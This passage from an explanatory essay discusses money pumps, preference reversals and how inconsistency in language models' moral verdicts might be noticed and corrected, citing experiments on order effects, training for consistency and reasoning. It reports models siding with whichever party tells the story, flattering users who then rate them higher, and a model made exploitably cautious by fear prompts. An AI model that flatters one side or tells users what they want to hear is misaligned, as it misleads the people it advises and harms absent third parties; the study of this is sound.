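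They also explain why a market might leave many errors alone. Suppose Priya takes part in an auction for a mug, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The mug is worth $5 to her, but she bids $8. If the next-highest bid is $6, she overpays by $1 and has a reason to bid less in future. If it is $4, she still gets the mug for less than it is worth to her, and if someone else bids $10, she loses the auction and pays nothing. In both of these last two cases her bid was just as mistaken, but the mistake cost her no money, so she has no reason to correct it.

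In their own experiment, Loomes and colleagues let people trade repeatedly without anyone pumping them. With experience, people's tendency to ask much more for a thing they own than they would pay for it faded, but preference reversal did not. An earlier experiment by Cox and Grether had found that reversals became less frequent and less lopsided in repeated auctions, but bidders there were partly following the prices they had just seen. List and Millimet (2004), however, report considerable evidence in *The Market* that market experience makes people more rational. The disagreement is about markets in general, and nobody disputes that people learn from being pumped directly.

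The philosopher Nick Beckstead offers two explanations for why we never hear of people losing money to pumps in real life. He thinks the more plausible one is that people who see a pump coming either change their preferences or stop acting on some of them. The other is that nobody offers them the trades. People who can refuse the trades can protect themselves without becoming consistent, but Chu and Chu's participants had to make them, so they could protect themselves only by changing their answers.

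### Who learns from a model's losses?

When an experimenter runs a money pump on Priya, she loses the money, notices the loss and changes her answers. With a language model, one party may lose the money, another may notice the loss and a third may change the model's answers. Possibly nobody notices the loss or changes the answers.

Suppose the broker has just taken $60 from the café chain. The loss doesn't change the model's weights, so the agent would make the same trades tomorrow. The chain has to notice that it paid three fees and ended up with its original supplier. It then has to work out whether the cause was the broker, its own instructions or a cycle in the model's judgments.

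Even if the chain finds the cycle, its cheapest remedy is probably to keep a ledger or stop dealing with the broker. Either would end its losses, and so its reason to complain, but the model would still have the cycle. Removing the cycle would require the chain to tell the developer, and the developer to reproduce the problem, prioritize it over other problems, retrain the model and release the result.

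The table follows the same path for other cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Who loses | Who is likely to notice | What probably changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A participant in Chu and Chu's experiment | The participant | The participant, within minutes | Her answers |
| The café chain's purchasing agent | The chain | The chain, if it checks its accounts | Its instructions or its ledger |
| Marta's approval from the hospital's ethics screen | The patients | Perhaps nobody | Nothing |
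| Advice that flatters one side of a quarrel | Mostly the other side | The other side, who isn't the customer | Nothing, or the advice gets more flattering |
| The shop in Anthropic's office | Anthropic | Anthropic | The model, its tools and its procedures |

The pressure to be consistent is weaker than in a market when the person who loses isn't the developer's customer. The patients can't switch to another ethics screen, and they may never learn that there was one. The pressure can even favor inconsistency, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the model that took their side. A developer that trains on such ratings rewards the model for telling each party to a quarrel that they did nothing wrong. Customers also choose a model for other reasons, such as price and programming skill, and they can't easily see how often its moral verdicts conflict.

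Anthropic's shop is the case most like Priya's, because Anthropic lost the money, trained the model and ran the experiment. Even there, much of the later improvement came from procedures around the model.

Publicity can make the pressure much stronger. If a newspaper prints two opposite verdicts that a chatbot gave on the same case, the developer may suffer far more damage than any user did. The correction can also spread faster than it would among people, because retraining a model changes every later conversation with it, whereas each of Chu and Chu's participants had to learn separately.

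A correction made under this kind of pressure may still be narrow. ChatGPT stopped taking sides on the trolley dilemma some time after Krügel and colleagues published its conflicting advice, but it is unknown whether their paper contributed to the change. Declining to take sides, which is Beckstead's second option of walking away, stops the model from contradicting itself, but only on dilemmas it recognises.

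### Training for consistency

Developers can search a model for conflicts before anybody loses money, and penalise them in training. A simulated loss then changes the model's weights, which a real loss wouldn't do. Andrews proposes using the size of the best Dutch book against the model as such a penalty. He also suggests having a second model invent new problems based on where the first has failed, so that the search for ways to exploit it could continue indefinitely.

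Andrews hasn't trained a model this way, but he describes encouraging results from related methods. Betz and Richardson (2023) made small language models more coherent by training them on their own outputs. Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced one kind of incoherence in models' predictions by penalising it directly. Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model only for forecasting real events well, and the opportunities for arbitrage against it still shrank.

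This last result probably won't carry over to moral verdicts. Actual events can't contradict one another, so a forecaster that gets closer to the truth also tends to become more coherent. Moral dilemmas have no such outcomes to check verdicts against. A developer can still reward a model when its verdicts agree with one another, but the model may learn to make them agree without judging any better.

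*Consistency Is Not Validity*, a paper from Google DeepMind, gives an example of this. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each of 156 dilemmas from classic novels, from the standpoint of a given ethical theory. The model then compared its own arguments in pairs, and training made the winners more likely. It judged every pair in both orders, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie. Training rewarded good arguments, so any increase in the consistency of the model's verdicts was a side effect.

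When the two options in an ambiguous dilemma swapped places, the model changed its verdict 14.3 percent of the time before training and 6.6 percent afterwards. But it hardly improved at judging quarrels. Before training, it sided with whichever party was telling the story in 45.3 percent of cases, and this fell only to 44.0 percent. After training, it also accepted the user's description of a problem slightly more often, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable from five choices fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent.

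The improvement didn't extend to all of the model's judgments that order can affect. When the researchers asked it which of two human-written arguments was better and then changed the order, it contradicted itself in 38.5 percent of cases, up from 29.9 percent before training. Loomes and colleagues' account of markets would lead us to expect something similar, because training corrects the errors it penalizes and can leave others unchanged.

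On both main measures, four well-chosen examples in the prompt worked better than training. With these examples, the untrained model changed its verdict after reordering in only 2.1 percent of cases and sided with both narrators in 26.8 percent. Four random examples also reduced verdict changes after reordering, to 4.3 percent, but did not make the model side with both narrators less often. However, the well-chosen examples increased how often the model accepted the user's framing, from 5.2 to 29.0 percent of cases, and how many of 587 clear-cut cases it called impossible to decide, from 5 to 32. The researchers trained only one small model, once with each method, and larger models may behave differently.

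Reasoning before answering can make a model more consistent without new training. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models from several families on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Models that wrote out their reasoning first satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, however, found that reasoning models still changed many of their moral verdicts when the instructions were moved. The tests are different, since a model can have preferences about gambles that satisfy the axioms and still change its verdict on a quarrel depending on who describes it.

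Tak and colleagues also found that reasoning made models easier to influence through emotion. One small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, normally chose the option with the higher expected payoff, so it would turn down a certain $5 for a 10 percent chance of $100, worth $10 on average. When the prompt told it to feel even mildly afraid, it never gambled. Such prompts lowered its compliance with the axioms only modestly, and always taking the $5 needn't break any of them. Someone who profits from the model's caution could therefore cost its owner an average of $5 each time it faces this choice, without exploiting any inconsistency.
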